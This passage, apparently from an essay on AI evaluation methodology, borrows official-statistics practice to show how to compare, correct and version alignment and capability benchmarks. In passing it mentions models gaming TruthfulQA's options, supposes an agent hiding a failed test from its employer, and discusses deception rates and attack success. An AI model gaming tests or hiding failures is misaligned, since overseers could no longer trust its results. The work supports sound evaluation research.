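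Cleaning the logs changes the population again. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* excluded conversations labelled as adversarial or explicit in WildChat, and those that ended in an immediate refusal. That is sensible in a study of everyday failures, but the resulting sample can't be used to weight harmful requests. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which studies how people's use of chatbots changes over time, found huge spikes in a later and larger version of WildChat that did not look like people having conversations, so it used only data from before September 2024. Dataset authors who draw items from logs should publish these exclusions.

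Most of the best logs are private. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* did its main analysis on conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, which the researchers could not release, and repeated it on WildChat so that others could check the work. A developer could publish how common each kind of conversation is without releasing the conversations, for example the share of customer-service conversations that involve a complaint. Outsiders would have to trust the figures, but they would know what the developer claims about its users.

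Rare behaviour is harder to measure. If a researcher reads 100,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no case of a certain kind of deception, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000 (the usual 95% upper bound for zero cases is 3 divided by the sample size). On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 3,000 cases a day.

Logs only record behaviour that models have had a chance to show. The original WildChat conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, and about three-quarters of them are with GPT-3.5. In that service the model could only write replies. It could not delete files, make payments or work with other agents, so no sample of those conversations could include a model that hides a failed software test from its employer. People also ask for what they think a model can do, so the mix of requests changes as models improve. Weights based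 on 2024 logs may be badly wrong for an agent that works alone for a day.

Researchers have to invent scenarios to test for such behaviour. These scenarios can show that a model will deceive someone under certain conditions, which may be all that a developer needs to know before release. But the share of scenarios in which the model deceives someone is not an estimate of how often it will do so in real use. The review of 210 benchmarks recommends calling this share an observed rate and reserving the word "probability" for figures calibrated against real use. The model may also recognise an invented scenario as a test because it looks artificial.

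## Can results be compared across datasets and laboratories?

Suppose one company reports that its model deceived users in 12% of test conversations, and a competitor reports 8% for its own model. A buyer can safely conclude that the second model is more honest only if the figures are comparable, meaning that the difference comes from the models and not from how the companies tested them. Statisticians also want figures to be coherent, so that users can combine them without contradictions. For example, the numbers of unemployed people in each region should add up to the national total.

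A model's alignment scores may conflict between parts of one dataset, between two datasets with the same label, or between two laboratories that use the same dataset.

### Parts of one dataset

The easiest check is to confirm that the results for each template add up to the 60 flagged answers. The researcher can also split the 50 templates at random into two halves and compare the failure rates. This is a weak check for a single model, because with the design effect of 3.7 the halves could differ by 11 points by chance. Splitting the items by origin is usually more informative, since a fault such as the inverted answer key in Anthropic's machine-written questions tends to affect every item from the same source.

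Results can also differ between parts of a test for good reasons, and an average may hide this. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on a safety test that government AI institutes ran on two models in ten languages. The French and English results differed by only about 1% on average. But both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on questions about private information, and 8 to 10 points worse on prompts that try to override the model's instructions. The privacy gap may well be chance, because it amounts to two or three answers out of 36. The gap on override prompts is 20 to 25 answers out of 251, which is harder to dismiss.

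A total score is even harder to interpret if its parts have opposite scoring rules. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the institutes' next exercise, which tested AI agents on tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information. An agent that refused a task passed if the task was malicious and failed if it was harmless. The overall pass rate of an agent that refused everything would therefore equal the share of malicious tasks in the test. Seah and colleagues suggest that a separate pass rate for each kind of task may be more informative.

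### One label, several measurements

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026. It lists every metric with its formula and any departure from the standard definition. Metrics that share a familiar label often use different units, judges and rules for combining results.

Benchmarks use the label "safety score" for different measures. In NESSiE, it is the share of cases in which the model withholds information it should not reveal, which a program checks by searching for keywords. In CASTLE, it is an equally weighted score for safety tailored to the individual user, and in MedSafetyBench, it is a weighted score for medical safety. A model that scores 90% on each has done three different things well. NESSiE also pairs each case with one in which the model should provide the information, and has a joint score for getting both right.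 A model that always refuses gets a joint score of zero.

Whether a high refusal rate is good depends on the benchmark. It is good on SafetyPrompts, which counts refusals of harmful requests, but bad on OR-Bench, which counts refusals of safe ones. T3 measures whether the model declines to answer when it is uncertain, which has little to do with harm.

"Attack success rate" usually means how often someone gets a model to break its rules, but Solanke found that some benchmarks count every success, some count different strategies, and some grade the severity of the answer. Beyer and colleagues add that researchers mix up results from one attempt per request with results from many. The next table applies four scoring rules to the same invented results, in which a tester tries 20 techniques on each of 50 harmful requests and 40 of the 1,000 attempts succeed.

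| What counts as a success | Calculation | "Attack success rate" |
|---|---|---|
| An attempt that gets a harmful answer | 40 of 1,000 attempts | 4% |
| An attempt that gets a severely harmful answer | 10 of 1,000 attempts | 1% |
| A request that gives way at least once | 15 of 50 requests | 30% |
| A technique that works at least once | 8 of 20 techniques | 40% |

All four are reasonable. A company worried about casual misuse might want the first, while one worried about a determined attacker might want the third. Problems arise when a reader compares one paper's 4% with another's 30%.

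Solanke acknowledges that the paper doesn't count how many labels clash across the whole catalogue, so its examples show that the problem exists but not how common it is. The paper proposes a standard register in which each benchmark's authors state exactly what a metric means, who or what judges the answers, how the results are combined, and where the definition is unusual.

The institutes' exercises show how easily such comparisons go wrong. The two models in the ten-language test gave acceptable answers about 85% and 74% of the time, while the two agents in the later exercise passed only about 46% and 23% of their tasks. Seah and colleagues warn that the models and tasks differ, but say the results may still indicate that safety is harder for agents. That may be right, but some of the drop comes from the scoring, which can make an incompetent agent look unsafe. On ambiguous tasks, an agent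 failed if it could not operate its tools. Tasks that the graders could not assess, for instance because of a technical fault, still counted towards the total. In English, agents failed to execute about 30% of the harmless tasks properly.

One strand of that exercise compared the effects of the dataset and the test settings, using tests of hacking skill, which measure capability rather than alignment. The UK, the EU and Australia ran two models on two benchmarks, Cybench with 40 tasks and Intercode with 79, and varied one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate more than anything else, because Cybench is much harder. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference, and a higher temperature reduced the performance of only one model. Two deception tests could also differ in difficulty, so a failure rate is hard to interpret without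 knowing which test produced it.

### Two reports of one trade flow

Trade statisticians have a neat check on comparability. When France sells cars to Italy, France records an export and Italy an import, so two offices measure the same flow independently. These paired figures are called mirror statistics. Eurostat summarises the gap between them with an asymmetry coefficient:

asymmetry coefficient = (first figure − second figure) / average of the two figures

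If France reports €100 million and Italy €110 million, the coefficient is −10/105, or about −0.1. The sign shows which country reports more, and statisticians drop it when they need only the size of the gap. The target is zero, but Eurostat warns that accurate figures can differ when the two countries follow different valuation rules. For example, import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values do not.

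The same formula could apply to two laboratories that run the same dataset on the same model. This is a proposal, since Eurostat's guidelines do not mention AI. If one laboratory finds a failure rate of 12% and the other 8%, the coefficient is 4/10 = 0.4.

The laboratories would have to agree to use failure rates. The same results expressed as pass rates, 88% and 92%, give a coefficient of only 0.04. Failure rates are the better choice for alignment because users worry about failures, but the coefficient becomes unstable when failures are rare. If one laboratory finds one failure in a thousand answers and another finds two, the coefficient is 0.67.

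Chance also produces some asymmetry. If the true failure rate is 10% and each laboratory runs the 500 prompts once, the gap between their results could reach 3.7 points by chance, a coefficient of 0.37. So 0.4 is only just outside what chance could explain. (The 3.7 is an upper limit. If the model answers most prompts the same way every time, chance explains much less.)

Opposite errors can also cancel out. Suppose one laboratory finds 14% on the sales prompts and 6% on the work prompts, and the other finds the reverse. Both report 10% overall, so the overall coefficient is zero. Eurostat's version for several countries avoids this by adding the sizes of the individual gaps before dividing. With two equal halves, that gives (8 + 8) / (10 + 10) = 0.8.

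The analogy breaks down in one respect. Both trade offices record the same shipment, whereas each laboratory asks the model afresh and gets its own set of answers. A gap may therefore come from the answers or from the grading. The laboratories can find out which by exchanging answers and grading each other's, as in this invented example:

| | Laboratory 1's answers | Laboratory 2's answers |
|---|---|---|
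| Laboratory 1's judge | 12% | 11% |
| Laboratory 2's judge | 9% | 8% |

Changing the judge moves the result by 3 points and changing the answers moves it by 1, so most of the 4-point gap comes from the judges. The exchange requires another 1,000 gradings but no new test runs.

### Three institutes test one model

The best real example of a repeated measurement comes from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government institutes. In October and November 2024, its US, UK and Singapore members ran the same public tests, mainly of capability, on one open model, Llama-3.1 405B. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the results for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table's last two columns, which are not in that document, compare each result with the American one.

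| Institute | Correct answers | Asymmetry in correct answers | Asymmetry in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 96.4% | – | – |
| UK | 94.8% | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| Singapore, first result | 89.9% | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| Singapore, corrected | 96.2% | 0.002 | 0.05 |

All three used the same general method, with eight worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, and the US and Singapore used the same examples. Yet Singapore's first result had almost three times as many wrong answers as the American one. The institutes shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and found two causes unrelated to mathematics. They had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning, and their programs extracted the final answer in different ways. Without a second laboratory, Singapore might never have found the problem, because its score of 89.9% was believable.

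On the second test, SQuAD2.0, the institutes deliberately prompted the model in different ways. The test includes questions that the accompanying text does not answer, and the institutes used it to see whether the model would invent something, which makes it the closest of these tests to alignment. The UK gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. With four examples added by Singapore, it scored 77.5. The US asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent time refining detailed instructions, and the model scored 82.7. The 9.4-point gap between the US and UK scores is about 19 times its standard error, so an ordinary confidence interval would not have led anyone to expect it.

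The first gap is like a clerical error in trade statistics, which the offices should find and correct. The second is like a difference in valuation rules. No correction would make the results of 73.3 and 82.7 agree, because the model was given plain instructions for one and carefully chosen instructions for the other. The institutes discussed reporting the whole range of results, which is more informative than picking one.

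Safety tests are also sensitive to small choices. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on one small open model several times, changing details such as the formatting around the prompt and the model's numerical precision. A careful researcher might have chosen any of these versions. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they left out the standing instructions that normally precede a conversation. Some of that first range may be chance, since it is the gap between the highest and lowest of five results. But when a paper reports that a new defence improves on someone else's published figure by 10 points, the difference may come only from formatting.

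Two laboratories that name the same benchmark may have tested on few of the same items. According to Beyer and colleagues, researchers often use a subset to save money, sometimes as few as 40 or 50 prompts, and many report little about how they chose them.

### Graders in different countries

In the ten-language exercise, laboratories shared the prompts, the models and the judge model, but each supplied its own human graders. Singapore ran all the tests, and each institute then graded the answers in the languages its staff knew. Japan and Australia also ran their own tests in Japanese and Mandarin. Vij and colleagues found that the judge model and the human graders disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. The highest rates were 18.9% for Japanese and 15.0% for Telugu.

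The asymmetry can be large even when the rate of disagreement is low. The asymmetries in this table are calculated from the full counts that the Japanese team published for 400 answers from each model.

| | Judge and humans agree | Unacceptable, according to humans | Unacceptable, according to the judge | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 81 (20%) | 41 (10%) | 0.66 |
| Model 2 | 95% | 30 (8%) | 11 (3%) | 0.93 |

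The judge agrees with the humans more often on Model 2, but misses a larger share of that model's bad answers. Most of Model 2's answers are acceptable to everyone, which raises the agreement rate. A laboratory that relied on this judge would report about half the failure rate that human graders would report for Model 1, and little more than a third for Model 2. These figures may overstate the judge's accuracy, because the human graders could see its verdicts.

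The human graders also differed in how they judged similar answers. For one prompt about disabling copyright protection, the model gave similar answers in English and French, but only the French grader thought the answer was detailed enough to act on. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and the other languages to real differences in the answers. The remainder, less than a fifth, may come from the graders.

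Sometimes the same item means something different in another country. One prompt concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team, which graded the Cantonese answers, pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, 50 years after Eliot's death, so a model that helps someone copy the poem there is doing nothing wrong. Even a perfect translation of the prompt would not fix this, because the laws differ.

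In the exercise with agents, the graders disagreed with one judge on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and with the other on 23–41%. Judging a long record of actions is harder than judging one reply. The organisers also kept the judges' verdicts off the main grading sheet this time, so the human graders were probably less influenced by them. The two exercises also used different models and tasks, and it isn't possible to say how much of the increase is due to each change.

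### The OpenAI and Anthropic exercise

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal tests for alignment problems on the other's models, so neither repeated the other's measurements. OpenAI (2025) says it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", partly because each company knows its own models better.

Using the same grader for every model can still produce an unfair comparison, as one of OpenAI's tests shows. The test used 60 forbidden questions from the StrongREJECT dataset, each disguised in about 20 ways, and an automatic grader scored the answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. After reading a large selection of the failures, OpenAI's staff concluded that grader errors explained most of the gap. The grader handled blunt refusals well but often misjudged answers that steered the user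 towards something harmless, and Claude models gave more such answers. In one case, a landlord asked how to turn away families and disabled people without breaking the law. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants, and the grader marked this as a failure.

Another test favoured the Claude models. It replayed conversations in which human testers had tried to make a model disobey its standing instructions, and the testers had developed them against particular OpenAI models. Claude models may have other weaknesses that these conversations don't test. OpenAI acknowledges this and says the Claude models' strong results were therefore to be expected. A test built from one model's failures is harder for that model than for others, even if every laboratory runs it identically.

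The two companies agreed on some broad findings. According to VentureBeat, both found that models trained to reason before answering resisted manipulation better than general chat models such as GPT-4.1. Agreement between different tests is in some ways better evidence than agreement on one test, because different tests are less likely to share a fault. But it supports only a rough ranking of the models, not a percentage. To compare their results directly, both companies would need to run at least one common dataset on the same models, in addition to their own tests.

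### Agreement on a wrong answer

Two laboratories that use the same inverted answer key will get the same wrong score, with an asymmetry of zero. Comparing two countries' trade records likewise fails to reveal smuggled goods, which neither country records. In the exercise with agents, Seah and colleagues found that both judge models tended to be more lenient than people, though both were stricter in Mandarin. If one laboratory used the first judge and another used the second, their scores might match well and still be too favourable. A low asymmetry coefficient is therefore better evidence that the scores are correct when the laboratories chose their judges and wrote their grading programs independently.

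Standardisation is the obvious way to reduce asymmetry, but it conflicts with independence. If every laboratory used the same 500 prompts, judge and instructions, the scores would be highly comparable, but none would reflect the lies that a model tells only under further questioning. Adopting a standard too early can also keep a poor measure in use, because a laboratory that developed a better test would have a good reason not to publish a score that nobody could compare with others.

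Statistical agencies deal with this by keeping a common core definition and publishing alternatives next to it, as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics does with unemployment. For a deception test, the core measure might be the share of plain falsehoods on a fixed set of prompts, with a named judge and basic instructions. Each laboratory would report that figure along with any others it considers more revealing, such as results for half-truths, longer conversations or prompts it has refined to elicit the model's worst behavior. The three institutes could have reported SQuAD2.0 this way, with the result for basic instructions as the core measure and the American result of 82.7 as an alternative.

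It is unclear who would choose the core. The most likely candidate is the ten-member network of government institutes now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network has completed its first guidance document. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) says it aims to help third-party evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. Shared methods would prevent accidents like the one with GSM8K, but laboratories can follow the same procedure and still disagree about whether a half-truth counts as deception.

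A core definition also has to be replaceable. Eurostat counts how many periods a statistical series has run without a break, but notes that a long series is not always desirable because the world may change enough to need new concepts. Reporting results under alternative definitions alongside the core results gives some warning that the core definition needs replacing. If the core figure keeps improving but the rate of half-truths does not fall, developers have probably learned to pass the core test, and the definition should be changed.

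## How should a dataset be kept current and corrected?

Replacing a core definition of deception, correcting an answer key or switching to a new judge changes every score that depends on it. Leaving the dataset alone is also risky, because the models and the world that the questions describe both change. Statistical agencies have the same problem whenever they update a price index, and they have rules for how soon to publish figures and how to revise them.

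### Old items and new models

Eurostat measures timeliness from the end of the period a statistic describes, and punctuality from the promised release date. If an office publishes its March figures on 30 April, the lag is 30 days. If it had promised them for 25 April, they are also five days late. Eurostat asks offices to explain long lags and late releases.

The idea needs some adapting because an alignment score doesn't describe a month or a quarter. Suppose the researcher wrote the 500 prompts in March 2025, a company released a model in June 2026, and a laboratory published the model's score that September. The score came out three months after the model, which is a long time if the company replaces its models twice a year. The prompts were also 15 months old when the model appeared. Eurostat's indicators have no equivalent of this second lag, because a survey collects fresh answers for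 every period.

Old prompts can poorly suit new systems. The used-car prompts assume a model that answers a customer's question. A dealer in 2026 might let an agent write the advertisements and edit the stock records, and no prompt in the set tests whether the agent deletes the fault from the inspection report.

The right answers can also change. TruthfulQA, the 2021 test of common falsehoods, asks when the most recent pandemic occurred and whether more than 20% of Americans have passports. Alex Turner's *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025) links to a review of 256 of its questions. The review found 19 that needed a date but had none, and by its estimate the answers to about 15 of those could plausibly change. Adding "in 2018" to the question would fix most of them. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025), which tested truthfulness in several languages, found that models handled questions of universal knowledge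 better than questions that depend on time or context.

A dataset's scores may come to measure something else even if all its answers stay correct. In 2021, larger models did worse on TruthfulQA because they were better at reproducing the misconceptions in their training text. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) report in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that by 2025 the most capable models usually scored highest. They point out that if every company successfully trained its models to be truthful, most of the remaining differences between scores would come from knowledge. The 2021 and 2025 scores are therefore hard to compare, even on identical questions.

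### Scores near the ceiling

Like AIR-Bench, many older academic tests have become saturated, with too many models near the top. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) responded with *Humanity's Last Exam*, a capability test of very hard academic questions that they hoped would be the last of its kind. Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the test, reports on its *Humanity's Last Exam* page that models scored below 10% at release. The best score on the page's August 2025 leaderboard was 25.3%. In November 2026, less than two years after the test's release, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, though with the help of tools.

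Stricter scoring can separate the top models again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple questions in families of four. The five best models succeeded on 96–98% of single attempts. When they had to succeed every time within a family, their average fell to 85.8%, with scores ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

The researcher with the 500 prompts could likewise pass a template only if the model is honest on all ten variants. Suppose two models deceive the user on 1% and 2% of prompts, independently across prompts. They would pass about 90% and 82% of the templates, so a gap of one percentage point becomes a gap of nearly nine. But the uncertainty also grows, because there are only 50 templates. The gap is about 1.3 times its standard error under either rule. The stricter rule may be a better measure of reliability, but it gives no more evidence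 about which model is more honest. Getting more evidence would require harder templates or more of them.

A near-perfect score on an alignment test may also be good news. If a model is honest on all 500 prompts, its developer can't use them to rank it against other honest models. The developer should still run them on each new version, because a sudden failure rate of 3% would be a useful warning. Developers can therefore stop using a dataset for rankings without retiring it entirely.

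### Revision policy

Statistical agencies routinely revise many of their figures. A first estimate of economic growth uses incomplete data, and later estimates use more complete data. Users accept these revisions because the agency follows a revision policy. It announces the schedule, explains each revision, keeps the old values available and marks series breaks, the points where a change of definition or method makes new figures incomparable with old ones. Under Eurostat's guidelines, the policy also sets how many times the agency will publish each figure.

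The maintainers of the 500 prompts might commit to releasing one new version every January, with a list of changes and the reason for each. Every published score would include the dataset's version number, and old versions and their scores would stay online. An error that reverses the meaning of a score, such as an inverted answer key, would justify a correction outside the schedule.

Eurostat has two formulas for the size of revisions:

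mean revision = (1/n) × Σ (later value − earlier value)

mean absolute revision = (1/n) × Σ |later value − earlier value|

An agency takes these averages over n periods, for example 20 quarters. A dataset's author is more likely to have one correction and scores from several systems, so the next example averages over systems instead. The scores, which are invented, are the percentages of honest answers before and after the author corrects some faulty items.

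| System | First score | Corrected score | Revision | Absolute revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 66 | +4 | 4 |
| B | 58 | 57 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 50 | 55 | +5 | 5 |
| Average | 56.7 | 59.3 | +2.7 | 3.3 |

The sign of the mean revision shows the direction of the original error. Here it is positive, so on average the first version made the systems look less honest than the corrected one does, perhaps because some honest answers counted as deceptive under the rubric. A negative sign would mean that the first version's scores were too high on average, which could happen if models could guess the right answers from the wording. For failure rates, the signs are reversed. The mean absolute revision shows how far a typical score moved in either direction. If one system gained five points and another lost five, the mean revision would be zero and the mean absolute revision would be five.

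Averages can hide changes that matter to a buyer. The three systems stay in the same order, but the gap between B and C shrinks from eight points to two. The author should therefore publish the revision to each system's score as well as the averages.

The mean revision of +2.7 doesn't show that the first version was biased against AI systems in general. Eurostat warns that a nonzero mean revision establishes bias only if it is statistically different from zero and definitions and methods have stayed the same. It recommends at least 20 quarterly or 30 monthly figures for the mean absolute revision. With these three systems, the 95% interval for the mean revision runs from −5.3 to +10.7, which includes zero. With 20 systems and the same average and spread, it would run from +1.2 to +4.2.

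Comparing the original and corrected scores of even 20 systems would show the effect of only one set of corrections. All 20 were scored on the same faulty dataset, so the revisions to their scores aren't independent, as revisions to figures for 20 separate quarters nearly are. Finding out whether an author's first versions are usually too harsh would require following that author through many revisions, and few alignment datasets have had more than one or two.

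### TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA was designed to test models' answers in their own words, but it also included a multiple-choice version with one correct answer and four or five wrong ones. The original procedure measured the probability a model assigned to each answer. Later, evaluators commonly showed the model all the options at once and asked it to choose. This allowed a shortcut, because several wrong options were often paraphrases of each other. Since only one option was correct, a model could rule out those with the same meaning and choose the odd one out, which was often right.

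In January 2025, more than three years after TruthfulQA came out, Turner (TurnTrout) published a simple decision procedure that could in theory score 79.6% on the benchmark without seeing the questions. A working version reached about 67%, while random guessing would get 22%. Turner had shown the TruthfulQA authors a draft, and they released a revised benchmark the day before the critique appeared on the AI Alignment Forum. The revision gives each question one correct and one incorrect answer. The authors chose the incorrect answer by hand to express the relevant misconception and, where possible, to match the correct one in length and format.

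Evans and colleagues ran the same models on the old and new versions instead of correcting the old scores. They found a very high correlation and concluded that past results were probably valid. They also argued that if models had been exploiting the extra options, capable models would have done better on the old version, but nearly all did better on the new one.

The second argument is weaker than it looks, because guessing is easier with two options. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest at random. It would score 80% on the new version and about 69% on the old one. In Turner's analysis, picking the odd one out succeeds 73% of the time. If the model used that trick for half of its guesses, its score on the old version would rise to about 79%, still below its score on the new one. The comparison would therefore reveal a model that always used the trick, but not one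 that used it half the time. The high correlation is better evidence, though it supports the old rankings more than the old percentages.

The new version of TruthfulQA had shortcuts too. Six months later, in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on the answer options without the questions, and it picked the correct option 83% of the time. They recommend having the model under evaluation write its own answer and a second model compare it with a reference answer, which is close to TruthfulQA's original intended use.

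Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, identified some of the clues. Using six simple features of an answer's wording, such as its length and number of negations, they separated correct from incorrect answers 68.9% of the time. Negation mattered most, since 25% of the true answers open with one, compared with 6% of the false ones. They then removed the pairs that contributed most to the pattern, leaving 476 of 790, and the same method was right only about 52% of the time on those. Fourteen open models ranked in nearly the same order on the shorter version as on the original.

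That is a substantial repair, but it changes what the dataset covers. As Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge, "no" is often the natural answer to a question about a popular misconception. Removing such pairs makes the test harder to game, but it also removes some of the most typical misconceptions. Other clues can also remain after one is removed. Chandak and colleagues tested a cleaned version of HellaSwag, a common-sense test, and their classifier scored 93% without seeing the questions, compared with 87% on the original.

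When a dataset is corrected, other datasets that reuse its items also need the corrections. HaluEval's question-answering set tests whether models can recognise invented answers, but its invented answers average 11.2 words and its accurate ones 2.3. According to Namjoo and colleagues, 10,000 of the 14,900 test examples in another benchmark, HaluBench, come from that set with their original labels, so HaluBench has the same flaw in answer length. Correcting HaluEval would not fix HaluBench unless someone also updated the copied items.

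### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam began with a good revision process, which paid outsiders to report errors until March 2025 and removed questions that were correctly flagged or that a model could easily answer by searching the web. A final set of 2,500 questions was announced on 3 April, with reasons for the changes. The earlier version was renamed "HLE-preview", and its scores were kept in a "Legacy" section. Scale AI described the models' performance on the two versions as similar but did not report the mean change in score, which would have shown users how similar.

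Four months later FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, found errors that this process had missed. The post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (bohaska, 2025) quotes its finding that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29% (±3.7 points) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the original expert reviewers had only a few minutes per question and didn't have to check the answer in full.

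FutureHouse blamed the incentives used to build the test, and the numbers support this. The makers sent a question to human reviewers only if leading models got it wrong. A question with a wrong answer key almost always passes that filter, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. Of more than 70,000 submissions, about 13,000 passed. If, hypothetically, only 5% of the submissions had wrong keys and all of those passed, they would make up about 27% of the questions sent to reviewers. An alignment dataset that keeps only the prompts that current models fail has the same weakness, since every model fails a prompt with a faulty rubric.

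By September 2025 the dataset's makers had checked the disputed subjects and revised their paper. They found an error rate of 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, so part of the dispute was about what counts as an error. At either rate, a chemist who answered every question correctly would still be marked wrong on many of them.

Other groups had meanwhile started making their own corrections. FutureHouse released a vetted subset of the chemistry and biology questions. In February 2026, Zhai, Wang and colleagues published *HLE-Verified*, a version of the whole test that they had checked and partly repaired. The exam's makers later issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, which independent testers were using by October 2026, some 15 months after the audit. One of these testers, Artificial Analysis, includes HLE-Diamond in its current index and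 lists the original exam among its "legacy evaluations" (*Intelligence Benchmarking*).

HLE-Diamond scores form a new series, and the old scores are unchanged. Artificial Analysis measured 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 on HLE-Diamond without tools. That score can't be compared with Claude Fable 5.2's 74.2% on the original exam, because the questions, tools and models all differ. A reader who sees only "HLE" next to each number wouldn't know this.

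### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a corrected version of SWE-bench, a capability test in which a model fixes real bugs in open-source software and a program tests the result. OpenAI released it in August 2024 after software developers screened tasks from the original for vague descriptions and unfair tests, leaving 500 tasks. OpenAI reported that its GPT-4o model solved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the verified ones. Some of that rise may have come from the removal of harder tasks, but reporting both results let users see how much the scores had changed.

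Eighteen months later, in February 2026, OpenAI said the corrected benchmark had lost its value too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports OpenAI's two reasons on its page about the benchmark. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the audited tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed and found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of them. So at least 82 of the dataset's 500 tasks, or about 16%, had faulty tests. The best models were then scoring about 81%. To score much higher, a model would have had to guess what the faulty tests required or remember the original fix.

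OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended a different one, SWE-bench Pro. That was reasonable, because models had been exposed to the solutions in training and repairing the faulty tests would not have changed that. But OpenAI did not issue restated scores, which leaves 18 months of published scores with no estimate of how wrong they are.

The audit was also likely to find only one kind of error. If a task's tests are too lenient, a model can pass with a bad solution, so the task is unlikely to be among those that o3 often failed. Similarly, if the researcher rechecks only the 60 flagged answers out of the 500, the deception rate will fall as some turn out to be honest, but it can't rise, because nobody has looked for missed lies among the other 440. An auditor should also check a random sample of those 440. Otherwise, whether the rate rises or falls will depend mainly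 on which answers the auditor checked.

Epoch AI dealt more openly with errors in its own capability test, FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems. On 11 May 2026, about 18 months after the launch, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and it promised updated scores after a human review. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reported that version 2 addressed errors in 42% of the problems and that 338 problems remained. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reproduces the follow-up, in which Epoch AI gave version 2 scores for a selection of notable models, the scores people were most likely to use. Scores rose, while the rankings stayed broadly similar.

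### Breaks and links

AILuminate, the safety benchmark discussed earlier, changed its evaluator between versions. Version 0.5, a 2024 trial, used a single judge model, Llama Guard, and covered seven categories of hazard. Version 1.0 uses a panel of models and covers 12 categories. MLCommons presented version 0.5 as a proof of concept that nobody should use to judge real products, so the change did not interrupt any important series of results. A later change of judge would be more serious, because the top grade leaves so little room for grading mistakes that a system could lose it under a slightly stricter judge.

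METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has a similar problem with its "time horizon", a measure of the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In January 2026 METR replaced its original set of 170 tasks with a set of 228 that had more long ones, and re-estimated the horizons of older models. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Models undoubtedly improved a great deal in between, but a growth rate computed from only those two figures would reflect both that progress and the change of tasks.

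Price statisticians have a standard way to bridge such gaps. When they replace a product in the index, they try to record both products' prices in the same month, so that they can separate the change of product from the change in prices. Evaluators can do the same by running some systems on both versions of a dataset. In the invented example above, the average score rose by 2.7 points. If a fourth system scored 54 on the old version and is no longer available, adding 2.7 would give it a linked score of 56.7 on the new one.

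Linking scores this way works better for averages than for individual systems. The three revisions ranged from −1 to +5, so the fourth system's revision could be far from their average of 2.7. If revisions follow a bell curve, the 95% range for one more system is about 16 points on either side, which makes its linked score almost useless. With 20 systems in the overlap and the same spread, the range would still be about 7 points on either side. A linked score is good enough to extend a graph of the general trend, but a hospital shouldn't use it to choose between two systems.

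Recomputing the old scores is better when it is possible. What it requires depends on what has changed:

| Change to the dataset | What someone needs to restate an old score |
|---|---|
| Removal of faulty items | The old result on each item |
| Corrected answer key | The model's saved answers |
| New judge or rubric | The saved answers, and a new round of grading |
| Rewritten or added items | The model itself, for new test runs |

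Only the last change requires access to the old model, which the company may have withdrawn. The rest require records that are easy to keep. Stanford AIMS Lab's *TruthfulQA-MC*, for example, preserves the results of 150 models on each of the 817 original questions. Anyone who thinks 50 of the questions are faulty can leave them out and recompute all 150 scores in a few minutes.

An author who rewrites part of a dataset can keep some items unchanged, which school examiners call anchor items. If 300 of the 500 prompts appear in both versions, users can compare an old model and a new one on those 300. This works only if the anchors have stayed equally hard, and a prompt that has been public for two years may have become easier because newer models have trained on it. The author can check this by comparing how much newer models improved on the anchors with how much they improved on fresh prompts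 of the same kind.

### When to correct

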